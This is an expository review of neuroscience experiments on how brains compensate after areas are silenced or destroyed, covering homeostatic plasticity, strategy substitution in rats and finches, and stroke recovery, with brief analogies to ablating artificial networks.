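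They then trained artificial recurrent networks on the same task, with two modules representing the hemispheres. The networks could withstand the silencing of one module even though neither had been silenced during training, and gating emerged without being built in. But this happened only if the links between the modules started out weaker than those within them and stayed frozen during training, and if the units were nonlinear. Some networks trained without these conditions still settled into stable states for left and right but were not as robust. Like the recurrent network that Calaim and colleagues damaged, these networks show that learning a task does not automatically make a network resilient. Storing the answer in several places does not make it resilient either if damage to one place spreads to the others.

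### When longer silencing does less harm

When researchers silenced the mouse premotor cortex, the brain recovered after the silencing stopped. *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories* (Goshen et al., 2011) found a case in which the brain adjusted while the silencing continued.

They studied the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming memories of places and events. Mice that receive a shock in a particular box later freeze when they return to it. Damaging or drugging the hippocampus soon after training abolishes this memory, but earlier work had found that doing so some weeks later had little effect. The usual explanation was that the cortex had by then taken over the memory and the hippocampus was no longer needed.

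Goshen and colleagues tested mice on a four-week-old memory while using light to silence excitatory neurons in CA1, one of the hippocampus's main subregions. The mice failed to show the memory when the light was on only during the five-minute test. They recalled it when the light came on 30 minutes before the test and stayed on throughout, roughly imitating the time course of a drug, even though this silenced the same cells for longer.

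Goshen and colleagues also measured a protein that neurons make after strong activity. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps recall old memories, was less active than usual after brief silencing and more active after prolonged silencing. They concluded that the hippocampus normally takes part in recalling even old memories, but that the brain can switch to other structures if it has time. If so, the drug studies missed the hippocampus's role because the switch happened before testing began.

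This result is striking, but it has other possible explanations. Switching off CA1 just as the mouse enters the box may put connected areas into an unusual state, which could disrupt recall even if those areas could normally manage without CA1. Half an hour of silencing might simply give them time to settle. Something similar happens over days in songbirds, whose song can recover after they permanently lose an area that seemed essential when it was briefly silenced. To show that the cingulate cortex supported recall during the prolonged silencing of CA1, an experimenter would have to silence both areas at once and see the memory disappear.

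The number of silenced cells matters as well as the duration. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reviews experiments on the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Lesions, drugs and optogenetic silencing that targeted the whole region often impaired memory formation but not recall. Silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of its cells that had been active during learning impaired both, while silencing a similar number of randomly chosen active cells did not. One possible explanation for why silencing fewer cells did more harm is that other regions can compensate for a silent dentate gyrus, but not for one that still sends signals that no longer match the memory. The review itself concludes only that researchers should ask under what conditions a region is necessary.

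### New cells that do not restore the old memory

When some cells in CA1 go quiet, others can become active almost at once. Trouche and colleagues (2016) tagged the neurons that were active while mice explored a place they associated with cocaine. These made up about 6 per cent of CA1's main excitatory cells, according to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*. When the researchers silenced these neurons with light, previously quiet cells began to fire and formed an alternative map of the place.

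The speed of the change suggests that silencing the active cells unmasked input that the quiet ones already received. But the new map did not do everything the old one did. The mice lost their preference for the place where they had received cocaine after Trouche and colleagues used the new map to re-encode that place as neutral.

CA1 still had a map of the room, which alone would suggest that the circuit had compensated, but the lost preference for the cocaine-paired side would suggest that it had not. The two changes also happen on different timescales. New cells can start firing with no change in synapses, but attaching a lasting new meaning to a place is learning, so fast compensation alone cannot explain the lost preference.

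### Disrupting human premotor cortex twice

O'Shea and colleagues (2007), in *Functionally Specific Reorganization in Human Premotor Cortex*, ran a comparable experiment on healthy people. After a stroke on one side of the brain, the premotor cortex on the other side is often more active when the patient moves the affected limb. This extra activity might help the patient move or might be a useless side effect of the damage. In patients, it is also hard to tell how much of the change developed over the preceding weeks.

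O'Shea and colleagues imitated the loss by applying about 15 minutes of TMS, at one pulse per second, over the left dorsal premotor cortex, the dominant area for choosing which movement to make. They then scanned the volunteers during a task that required choosing a movement according to a visual cue. The volunteers did as well as before, but the right dorsal premotor cortex and connected areas near the midline had become more active.

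The extra activity occurred when the volunteers had to choose a movement, but not when they only had to carry one out. Stimulating the neighbouring sensorimotor cortex did not produce the same pattern. Both results are evidence against a general rise in excitability or effort, which would probably have appeared in other conditions too.

The experimenters then applied TMS to the right premotor cortex as well, and performance got worse. The right side's activity was therefore helping the volunteers choose their movements after the left side had been disturbed.

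### Silencing the suspected substitute

O'Shea's design and the comparison between one-sided and two-sided silencing in mice use the same test. If region B compensates for region A, silencing both should produce the deficit that is missing when only A is off. Researchers can run the equivalent test on a transformer by ablating a head together with its suspected backups.

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes another example, from the auditory cortex. Researchers cooled the primary auditory cortex separately from the dorsal zone, an adjoining area that lesions of the primary cortex often damage by accident. Only cooling both together produced a deficit in locating sounds as large as the one usually attributed to losing the primary cortex. The joint test therefore also showed that researchers had mistaken the effect of losing both areas for the effect of losing one.

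The test has limits. Suppose, for example, that an animal gets 90 per cent of trials right when intact and 50 per cent when guessing.

| What B does | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | B's activity when A is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over A's work only when A is off | 90 | 90 | 50 | Rises |
| Always does the same work as A, and either is enough | 90 | 90 | 50 | Stays the same |
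| Fires more because A no longer inhibits it, to no effect | 90 | 90 | 90 | Rises |
| Always does a different part of the task from A | 75 | 75 | 60 | Stays the same |

Silencing both regions shows whether B's extra activity helps with the task or is only a release. But the scores in the top two rows are identical, so only a recording from B shows whether it changed its activity when A was silenced or had been doing enough all along. The modular mice seem closer to the second row, at least in holding the memory, and the human volunteers closer to the first. Researchers therefore need to record from B, silence both regions together, and silence B alone, because a poor score with both silenced would mean little if silencing B alone did as much damage.

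Even a complete set of measurements can mislead if the silencing spreads beyond its target or disturbs something more general, such as alertness or the ability to move. Testing a simpler task that uses the same movements helps to rule this out. Incomplete silencing can also mislead. If a tenth of A's cells keep firing, they may be enough to perform the task, and we could then infer nothing about B from a good score.

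### How brief is brief enough

None of these experiments directly shows that synapses stayed the same. The evidence for that is timing, which is stronger in some cases than in others. Planning activity in the mouse returned within a fraction of a second, which leaves hardly any time for lasting Hebbian change, although short-lived changes in synaptic strength could still have contributed. Half an hour of silencing in the hippocampus is long enough for Hebbian plasticity, so the switch to other structures might have involved strengthened synapses. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* raises the same caveat about temporary silencing in general, because some plasticity can occur very rapidly.

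The after-effects of a long train of magnetic pulses outlast the stimulation by minutes, and many researchers think they depend partly on weakened synapses. If so, the intervention in O'Shea's experiment itself involved plasticity, even if the right hemisphere's response did not require any.

Even when each silencing lasts only moments, repeating it over days can allow slow plasticity to affect the results. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that silencing the secondary motor cortex on one side severely impaired mice's movements towards the opposite side on the first day, but had little effect on later days. More neurons in the unsilenced hemisphere had come to encode movements towards their own side, and silencing that hemisphere too brought the deficit back. This compensation had taken days to develop, so a positive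 result on the double-silencing test doesn't show how quickly a substitute appeared.

Animals may also notice the light or the cold and learn to respond differently on those trials, especially if correct answers still earn a reward. Withholding rewards on silenced trials, or giving them at random, leaves less opportunity to learn another method, but an animal that can tell the trials apart may then change its behaviour because the rewards differ. Researchers can check for such learning by comparing the first few silenced trials with later ones. If the deficit is already small on the first trial, practice with the silencing cannot explain why it is small. If the deficit shrinks over a session, that suggests learning, even if each silencing was brief.

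## Following circuits for days: homeostatic plasticity

A neuron that loses part of its input usually fires less until homeostatic plasticity restores its activity, which typically takes hours to days. This slow recovery may explain why an animal can fail a task minutes after researchers silence a brain area, but perform it normally a few days after they destroy the same area.

### Synaptic scaling

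The best-known form of homeostatic plasticity is synaptic scaling, which researchers first described in 1998 in cultured cortical neurons. They measured the current that a neuron receives when a synapse releases a single packet of transmitter. Blocking the culture's activity for a long period made these currents larger. When they blocked inhibition instead, the neurons at first fired more, but over 48 hours the currents shrank and firing returned almost to normal. Each synapse seemed to change in proportion to its original strength.

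Suppose a neuron has four inputs with strengths of 10, 6.4, 4 and 2, which total 22.4, and it fires when the total exceeds 17. If a lesion destroys the source of the 6.4 input, the total drops to 16 and the neuron falls silent. If the neuron then multiplies the strengths of its surviving synapses by 1.4, they become 14, 5.6 and 2.8. The total returns to 22.4 and the neuron fires again.

The strongest surviving synapse is still five times as strong as the weakest. If the neuron had reached the same total by adding an equal amount to each synapse, the strongest would be only about three times as strong as the weakest. Much of what a neuron has learned is thought to lie in the relative strengths of its synapses. Multiplying all the strengths by the same factor preserves their ratios, so it changes how much the neuron fires but not which inputs it favours.

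A scaling factor of 1.4 is realistic. *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors* reports that 48 hours without firing raised the average current in mouse cortical neurons from 19.7 to 28.0 picoamperes, and that the increase was multiplicative.

Other experiments cast doubt on the common factor. In *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, researchers ranked the currents from treated and untreated cultures by size and divided each treated value by the untreated value of the same rank. A common factor would give the same ratio throughout, but the ratio rose steadily across at least three quarters of the range. Data from three laboratories showed the same pattern. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* reports that blocking activity in the living hippocampus also enlarged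 synaptic currents without scaling them in proportion. If strong synapses gain proportionally more than weak ones, scaling restores a neuron's firing but also slightly increases the relative influence of its strongest inputs.

Researchers also disagree about whether scaling is triggered by a fall in the neuron's own firing or by a loss of incoming transmitter. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* argues that the loss of transmitter is what causes excitatory synapses to strengthen. If the trigger is reduced firing, fast compensation that restores a circuit's firing within milliseconds of a loss leaves nothing for scaling to correct. But if the trigger is reduced transmitter, a neuron that has lost an input may scale up its synapses even after its firing has recovered.

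### Intrinsic plasticity

A neuron can also become more excitable without any change in its synapses. Its membrane contains channels that let charged atoms through. Sodium channels raise the voltage and start a pulse, while potassium channels generally lower it again. A neuron with more open sodium channels or fewer open potassium channels therefore needs less input to fire. Desai and colleagues described this kind of homeostatic change in cortical neurons in 1999, and physiologists call it intrinsic plasticity. *Postnatal development of electrophysiological and morphological properties* lists sodium, calcium and potassium channels as possible means of changing excitability.

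In the example above, the neuron could have lowered its threshold from 17 to 12 instead of strengthening its synapses. It would then fire with the remaining input of 16. The lower threshold might also let it respond to inputs that had never made it fire. In a recording of spikes, these new responses would look just like unmasking through a loss of inhibition, although the neuron itself had changed.

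Most neurons probably use both methods. *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits* reports the effects of deleting the gene for Rem2, a protein that limits excitability, from scattered neurons in the visual cortex of mice. In brain slices, those neurons fired spontaneously at 0.52 spikes per second, compared with 0.15 in normal neurons. Another proposed mechanism, in which inactive neurons compensate by producing longer pulses, has not held up. *Unreliable homeostatic action potential broadening in cultured dissociated neurons* reports that most studies in living animals saw no change in the pulses' duration.

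### Activity in the living visual cortex

A neuron culture in which a drug has stopped all firing is very different from a brain that has lost one input. Two experiments published together in 2013 tested whether activity in living cortex also returns to its usual level.

Keck, Keller and colleagues (2013), in *Synaptic scaling and homeostatic plasticity in the mouse visual cortex in vivo*, destroyed part of the retina in mice. Activity in the visual cortex dropped, then gradually rose over the next 48 hours. Over the same period, dendritic spines and the currents from single packets of transmitter grew. The return of activity therefore coincided with the strengthening of synapses, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

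*Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents* (2013) came from the laboratory that first described synaptic scaling. Hengen, Lambo and colleagues kept one eye of young rats closed and recorded from the visual cortex for days while the animals moved freely. Firing fell over the first two days and returned to its original level over the next two or three, even though the eye was still closed. The rebound occurred in both sleep and waking. Inhibitory and excitatory neurons seemed to follow different time courses.

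In both experiments, average activity stayed low for a day or more, so any fast compensation had failed to restore it. Firing later recovered without restoring sight, because the closed eye still supplied no image. Scaling in the four-input example likewise restored the neuron's total drive but not the information the lost input had carried.

An average can also hide neurons that never recover. In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) removed an eye from adult mice and imaged the same neurons repeatedly. Only some of the excitatory neurons regained their activity, and the inhibitory neurons did not. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to be active together before the eye was removed. By contrast, in *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, individual neurons recorded in young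 rats returned to their own earlier firing rates. The studies differed in the animals' age, the type of deprivation and the recording method, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

### Skills that survive lesions but not silencing

None of these experiments shows that homeostasis restores a behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They chose skills that an animal cannot practise by accident in its cage, so they could separate spontaneous recovery from relearning.

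In the first skill, rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. The second was the courtship song of male zebra finches. A small nucleus called Nif excites a larger one called HVC, which generates the song's timing. Earlier studies had found that rats that lost motor cortex and finches that lost Nif could still perform these skills.

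| Animal | What happened to the area | Time of test | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Drug silenced part of motor cortex | 1.5 hours later | Severely impaired |
| Rat | Lesion destroyed motor cortex | First tested 5 to 10 days later | Intact |
| Finch | Drug silenced Nif on both sides | Within about 20 minutes | Severely degraded |
| Finch | Toxin destroyed Nif on both sides | First song, two days later | Similar to before |
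| Finch | Current destroyed Nif on one side | From about 1.3 hours later | Partly degraded, normal by the second day |

The drug affected a much smaller volume of the rats' cortex than the earlier lesions had destroyed, but it did more harm. One rat that went through both procedures performed badly under the drug, but had lost none of its skill when tested ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex. In five other rats, stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the lever presses, even though the stimulation was too weak to move a resting rat. So too much activity in the area could impair the skill, as well as too little.

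The finches with a silenced Nif produced something like the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. To check whether the drug had leaked into HVC, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose above Nif and closer to HVC, and the song did not change. They concluded that the sudden loss of excitation from Nif had stopped HVC from working properly.

To follow HVC through the recovery, the researchers implanted electrodes and then damaged Nif on one side with an electric current while the birds were singing. The current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif in four of eleven birds. In these four, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply, then regained nearly two thirds of the loss in about three and a half hours. Its pattern of activity during song was also very different at first, but by the third day it differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such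 recordings. Birds with more damage to Nif showed larger initial changes in HVC, so the changes probably came from the damage rather than from the current itself.

Otchy and colleagues then modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, each of which excites the next. When they removed the input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their threshold, and activity travelled along the chain more slowly or stopped before the end. They then let each neuron gradually adjust according to its own activity. The chain recovered whether the neurons adjusted their thresholds, their electrical resistance or the strength of their synapses. As the model predicted, the birds at first sang more slowly and broke off early.

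### Why this recovery is not relearning

Neither the finches nor the rats could have found their errors through practice. A bird relearns a song by singing, hearing the result and correcting its mistakes, but the finches that lost Nif on both sides did not sing for the first day, and their first songs afterwards already had their old form. The rats had no access to the lever while they recovered.

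The recovery still involves plasticity. HVC without Nif's input went from working badly to working well, so something lasting in its neurons or synapses presumably changed. But on the homeostatic account, this change needs no information about the song, because each neuron corrects only its own level of activity. The order of the notes is stored in the chain of connections, which the lesion left intact, so the old song returns once enough neurons reach their thresholds again.

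The evidence for homeostasis itself is indirect. Otchy and colleagues did not measure synapses or ion channels, and they say that other mechanisms could be responsible. The two main findings also come from different birds. The birds whose HVC they recorded had lost Nif on one side only and were singing again within hours, so they had some practice. But the structure of their HVC activity recovered mostly overnight, when they were not singing, so practice is an unlikely explanation for them too.

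Silencing Nif may not always disrupt song. Otchy and colleagues mention an earlier study in adult birds that found no obvious effect, though they question the drug doses it used. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time, and the songs of four birds did not change significantly. Such a brief disturbance is much milder than silencing all of Nif with a drug, but the result suggests that HVC can tolerate some interference.

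Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* if other circuits need its activity in order to work but get no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on. Nif seems to be permissive for a song the bird already knows, although young birds need it to learn one. Homeostasis can compensate for the loss of a permissive input, because any source of extra excitability will do, but it can't replace the information or computation that an instructive input supplies.

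Rapid recovery alone doesn't show that an area was permissive. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes mice that had to detect faint visual patterns. The mice did badly when researchers used light to silence their primary visual cortex on a third of trials. When they instead silenced it throughout each daily session, the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. The obvious homeostatic explanation is that another area had adjusted to the missing input.

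Two results are evidence against a homeostatic explanation. First, the visual cortex worked normally between sessions, so any homeostatic adjustment should have worn off and the mice should have started each session badly, but they didn't. Second, when the researchers went back to silencing the cortex on only a third of trials, the deficit returned on the first day. The researchers concluded that the mice normally rely on the visual cortex and had learned to use another area when it was unavailable. However, the light suppressed only about three quarters of the cortex's firing, so the remaining quarter may have helped.

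### A normal song from an abnormal circuit

In Otchy's finches, song and neural activity recovered together. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) found that the song recovered more completely than the circuit. They injected the HVC of adult male finches with a virus that made many inhibitory neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin. These neurons could still fire but not release transmitter, so they had no effect on other cells.

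The songs began to deteriorate two to five days after the injection, as the toxin took effect, and by day 10 they no longer resembled the originals. Their structure began to reappear around days 40 to 50, and by about day 70 they were very similar to the originals. Birds that received a harmless virus sang normally throughout.

The disturbed songs varied too much to compare neural activity from one performance to the next, so Torok and colleagues concentrated on recordings made at night. Five days after the injection, they saw swings in HVC's voltage almost four times the size of those in control birds. The rate of these swings returned to normal around day 50, as the songs became regular again. The precise timing of spikes relative to slow voltage waves also recovered.

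Other measures did not return to normal. HVC neurons fired above the control level for the first few days, fell below it after day 20, and were still below it at day 70. In the next nucleus along the song pathway, firing changed in the opposite direction. The slow waves in HVC also remained unusually strong. These recordings came from resting birds, so activity during song may have returned to normal. But they show that a circuit can regain its output without returning to its former state.

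The low firing rates do not fit a simple account in which every neuron returns to its own set level. Torok and colleagues suggest that the circuit reorganised into a new state that can produce the old song. At day 25, HVC contained about three times the usual number of microglia, which are immune cells that help remodel synapses. The number was back to normal by day 90.

Young finches cannot learn a song without a nucleus called LMAN, which adds variation to their attempts. Torok and colleagues destroyed LMAN in three birds before injecting the virus. These birds' songs broke down and recovered on the same schedule as other birds' songs, so the recovery doesn't depend on the circuit for juvenile learning. But the birds kept singing through the two months, and practice may have helped in some other way, which makes the case against relearning weaker here than in Otchy's experiment.

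### Homeostasis within minutes

Experiments on fruit-fly larvae show that plasticity can take minutes instead of days, so fast compensation can involve changes to synapses. At the junction between a nerve and a muscle, the nerve releases packets of transmitter, and receptors on the muscle respond to them. Researchers can apply a toxin that blocks some of these receptors, so each packet has less effect.

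Suppose a nerve pulse normally releases 50 packets and each adds 1 unit of excitation to the muscle, for a total of 50. If the toxin halves the effect of each packet, the total falls to 25. The muscle then sends a chemical signal back to the nerve, which raises its release to about 100 packets, and the total returns to 50. *C-terminal Src Kinase Gates Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity and Regulates Fasciclin II Expression* describes this signal and the nearly normal excitation that results.

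The adjustment takes only minutes, according to *The Maintenance of Synaptic Homeostasis at the Drosophila Neuromuscular Junction Is Reversible*. It involves changes in how much calcium enters the nerve ending and how many packets are ready for release. Frank, James and Müller (2019), in *Homeostatic control of Drosophila neuromuscular junction function*, review the many molecules involved. Frank also led the 2006 study that showed how quickly the response begins.

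The junction also has a slower process that maintains the adjustment. Nearly every mutation or treatment that blocks the fast response also blocks long-term maintenance, but some block only the maintenance. So a homeostatic change can begin within minutes but need additional molecules to last.

This is plasticity because the nerve ending itself changes how much transmitter it releases, even though the change is as fast as some of the effects that physiologists attribute to unmasking. A larval nerve-muscle junction is very different from the mammalian cortex, where scaling is usually much slower, but *Maintenance of homeostatic plasticity at the Drosophila neuromuscular synapse* notes that scaling can be faster in some conditions. So if an injected drug takes 20 minutes to act, both homeostatic and Hebbian plasticity may have begun by then.

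### What a test after several days measures

A researcher who destroys a brain area usually wants to know how the rest of the brain, otherwise unchanged, would perform without it. A test given days later is confounded because the remaining neurons have by then adjusted to the loss.

Retuning can distort conclusions about both the lost part and the surviving ones. The neuron in the scaling example had inputs of 10, 6.4, 4 and 2, and a threshold of 17.

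| Constructed example | Total input | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.4 | Yes |
| Input of 6.4 removed, tested at once | 16 | No |
| Input of 6.4 removed, tested after scaling | 22.4 | Yes |
| Only the input of 4 removed from the intact neuron | 18.4 | Yes |
| Input of 4 removed as well, after scaling | 16.8 | No |

The late test suggests that the first input was unnecessary and that the input of 4 is essential, although the intact neuron could fire without the input of 4. The second area still sends the same signal as before, but the neuron has come to depend on it more. Someone who silenced both areas in this way might wrongly conclude that the second had taken over the work of the first.

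Retuning may also extend well beyond the damaged area. Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-and-dynamical similarity predicts compensatory brain areas driving the post-lesion functional recovery mechanism*, simulated brains of 68 regions, with wiring based on scans of 49 healthy people. They deleted one region and adjusted inhibition in the others until each fired near its target rate again. The regions most involved in the readjustment tended to lie near the deleted region or have connections similar to its own. The simulation assumes that brains restore a target rate, so it isn't evidence that they do. But if they do, a scan could show changes in many regions that are only correcting their own firing.

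Lesions can cause lasting damage elsewhere in the brain too. In the mice that had to detect faint patterns, destroying the visual cortex killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends it visual input. A deficit that remains after a week may therefore be partly due to the loss of those neurons.

Testing immediately avoids retuning but not the downstream disruption that Otchy and colleagues found. Ablations in a network with frozen weights can cause similar disruption, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, but the network never retunes afterward.

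## Behaviour after brain damage: the same score by another strategy

The finches that lost Nif eventually sang their old song again, but after other kinds of brain damage, animals often regain their score on a test without regaining the behaviour that originally produced it. For instance, a rat may collect as many food pellets as before but reach for them with a different movement. A researcher who only counted pellets might conclude that the rat had recovered, or that the damaged area had never been involved in reaching.

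### Recovery and compensation

When stroke researchers say that a patient's behaviour shows "compensation", they mean strategy substitution: the patient reaches the same goal in a different way. They reserve "recovery" for the return of the old way. Levin, Kleim and Wolf (2009), in *What Do Motor "Recovery" and "Compensation" Mean in Patients Following Stroke?*, draw the distinction at three levels:

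| Level | Recovery | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | Tissue that had stopped working works again | Other tissue takes on the function |
| Movement | The patient moves in the same way as before | The patient makes a different movement |
| Task | The patient does the task with the usual limb | The patient uses another limb or part of the body |

According to *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke*, the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, an international panel, counts recovery as true only if the patient regains the movement patterns available before the injury.

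Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026) point out in *How deep is your recovery?* that the same improvement can count as recovery at one level and compensation at another. Some people who cannot straighten their arm after a stroke reach for a glass by leaning their trunk forward. The hand gets to the glass, so its movement has recovered, but the trunk is compensating for the elbow. Whether a patient succeeds also depends on how the researcher words the task. A patient who picks up the glass with the unaffected arm succeeds if the task is "move the glass" but fails if it is "move the glass with the affected arm".

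Caronni and colleagues go further and argue that, at the level of neurons, improvement long after a stroke is always compensation. The dead neurons do not grow back, so even a patient who moves exactly as before must be relying on surviving neurons that have adapted. They would rather ask how deep a recovery goes than whether it is "true". A test score measures only the outermost level, so a researcher who wants to know what a brain area computes needs evidence from deeper levels.

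### Reaching for food after motor cortex damage

Rats can learn to reach out with one forepaw, grasp a food pellet and bring it to the mouth. Damage to the motor cortex on the opposite side impairs this skill, but the rats' success rate improves substantially over the next two weeks. Many researchers inferred that the movement gradually returned to normal. Whishaw tested this in *Loss of the innate cortical engram for action patterns* (2000) by analysing the movements as well as the success rate in rats with lesions of different types, sizes and locations.

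At first the rats had extreme difficulty reaching at all, which Whishaw attributes to the loss of an inborn programme in the cortex for skilled movements. They then became more successful by using compensatory movements, but their normal movements did not return.

*Motor improvements after focal cortical ischemia in adult rats* (2005) describes an even clearer case. The researchers blocked the blood supply to the forelimb area of the motor cortex on one side and tested the rats for up to three weeks. By the end, the rats were as successful at reaching as before the lesion, but their forelimb movements had changed permanently. A skilled walking task gave similar results. Success was unrelated to lesion size. From the success rates alone, the researchers could reasonably have concluded that this part of the cortex was unnecessary for reaching.

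Whether a test reveals the change can depend on how it defines success. *Long-term functional recovery and compensation after cerebral ischemia in rats* reports separate counts for pellets obtained by any means and for properly successful reaches. Twenty-five days after a stroke, untreated rats could still obtain pellets but remained clearly impaired on the stricter measure. Rats given an anti-inflammatory drug soon after the stroke matched uninjured animals, with a success rate of 50 per cent.

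Some animals do keep or regain the old movement. *Skilled Reaching and Grasping in the Rat* describes rats with damage to the corticospinal tract, the fibres running from the cortex to the spinal cord. One rat, filmed before the operation and eight days after it, made nearly the same sequence of movements both times, and the same digit touched the food first. In *Confirmation of the Enhancement Effect of ANCE Treatment on Functional Recovery*, macaques with motor cortex lesions again picked up pellets between thumb and index finger much as they had before, although the index finger sometimes moved less independently of the other fingers.

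A new strategy does not guarantee a good score either. *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion* reports on six macaques with cortical lesions that had to pick pellets out of horizontal slots. The three that changed their mix of movement types regained 11, 36 and 60 per cent of their performance, while the three that kept their old mix regained 77 to 91 per cent. However, the monkey that regained 77 per cent bent its wrist at a different angle than before, so whether an animal "moved as before" depends on what the researcher measures.

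### What returned in mice and macaques

Otchy and colleagues' rats could still perform their lever-press sequence after losing motor cortex. Results like this led some researchers to propose that rodents stop needing the primary motor cortex (M1) for a well-practised skill, while primates still need it. In *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension*, Aparicio, Ghuman and colleagues (2026) suspected that the difference lay in the tasks, because the rodent tasks often required only coarse movements, so they measured reaching and grasping separately in rodents and primates.

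Two macaques learned to reach for targets on a touchscreen and, in a separate task, to grasp and lift an object. After an M1 lesion, their reaches were at first slower and less direct. Reaching had recovered by day 11 in one monkey and day 15 in the other, but on those days both were still significantly slower at the grasping task. Three other macaques retrieved pellets from small wells, a task that combines reaching and grasping. Their grasps took much longer after the lesion. Their reach times did not change significantly, though the change came close to significance in all three, so their reaches may have slowed slightly. All three regained their grasp after weeks or months of rehabilitation.

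Four mice practised a similar pellet task for eight weeks before the lesion. Afterwards their success rate fell from 60 to 16 per cent. They aimed at the pellet as accurately and reached for it as quickly as before, but they opened the paw too wide (5.3 millimetres on average instead of 3.8) and took more than twice as long to grasp. In intact mice, M1 neurons that send signals towards the brainstem stayed active during the task through about three months of training, which is further evidence that practice had not made M1 redundant.

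These mice's score collapsed, so they are not an example of reaching the same score by another strategy. The study matters here because M1 would have seemed unnecessary if the researchers had timed only the reach part of the movement. A normal reach time also does not prove that the old reach survived. Aparicio and colleagues allow that the shape of the monkeys' reaches may have changed even though their duration and length returned to normal. They suggest that other motor areas took over the reach through existing connections, possibly with help from homeostatic plasticity, but they did not test this.

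### Two ways to solve a maze

Film can reveal a new movement, but it can't distinguish between two strategies that produce the same movement. In the 1940s, psychologists found a way to separate such strategies with a plus-shaped maze. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and finds food in the west arm. It can learn to go to that place, guided by landmarks in the room, or it can learn to turn left at the junction. Its behaviour looks the same during training whichever it has learned (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*).

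The experimenter can tell whether a rat has learned the place or the turn with a single probe trial that starts from the north arm. The rat still goes west if it has learned the place, but turns left again, into the east arm, if it has learned the turn.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, combined this test with brief silencing. They trained rats for 14 days, four trials a day, and gave them probe trials on days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each probe, they injected a local anaesthetic into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure that supports habits. Other rats received salt water.

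| Silenced area | Choice on day 8 | Choice on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Place | Turn |
| Hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

As training went on, undisturbed rats switched from going to a remembered place to repeating a learned turn. But when Packard and McGaugh silenced the caudate nucleus on day 16, the rats went to the place, so they must still have known where the food was. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes the place strategy as "un-masked", applying the word to a whole strategy rather than to a single neuron's response.

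The caudate nucleus guided the rats' choices until the injection silenced it. But both strategies lead to the food on an ordinary trial from the south arm, so rats with a silenced caudate nucleus would probably still have scored well on day 16. Without the probe trial, an experimenter could have wrongly concluded that the caudate nucleus had no part in the task.

The results from day 8 show that a backup strategy has to exist before an animal can fall back on it. Silencing the hippocampus then left the rats with no preference, presumably because most had not yet learned the turn well enough. Eight days later, the same injection had no visible effect. (The group result on day 8 is ambiguous, since an even split could mean that all the rats were guessing or that half of them already used the turn.)

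Experimenters can also shift the balance between the strategies. In a later experiment, Packard injected glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus still went to the learned place on day 16, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus already repeated the learned turn on day 8. Goodman adds that the preferred strategy depends on how much training the animals get, what they can see around the maze and how stressed they are. Two laboratories could therefore silence the same structure in the same maze and reach different conclusions about whether the task depends on it.

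### Learning to fear a place without the hippocampus

The rats in the maze already knew both strategies when the anaesthetic took effect, but in some fear experiments, rats lose the hippocampus before any training. They can often still learn to freeze in a box where they were shocked, even though losing the hippocampus soon after training largely abolishes the memory of the box.

Wiltgen and colleagues (2006), in *Context Fear Learning in the Absence of the Hippocampus*, found that rats without a working hippocampus could acquire this fear but needed more training than intact rats. Other regions can evidently support the learning. One explanation for the difference between damage before and after training is that an intact hippocampus dominates the learning and keeps other regions from storing much themselves, so later damage removes the only good copy of the memory.

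Zelikowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal microcircuit underlies contextual learning after hippocampal loss*, looked for the brain areas that substitute for a damaged dorsal hippocampus. By also damaging two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortices, they found that learning after the hippocampal damage depends on these areas and on communication between them.

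Freezing alone does not show whether these rats learned the same thing as intact rats. A rat might fear the whole box, or only its smell or the feel of its floor. It would freeze in the original box either way, but a rat that feared only the floor should also freeze in a very different box with the same floor.

### Switching to an old strategy or learning a new one

The rats in the maze changed strategy within minutes of the injection and without any practice trials, so the place strategy must already have been available. The rats without a hippocampus had to learn in a different way, which took extra training. Both are cases of strategy substitution, but only the switch in the maze is a candidate for fast compensation. In neural rerouting, by contrast, another region restores or performs the same computation, as one hemisphere did for the other in the mice that had to remember a lick direction.

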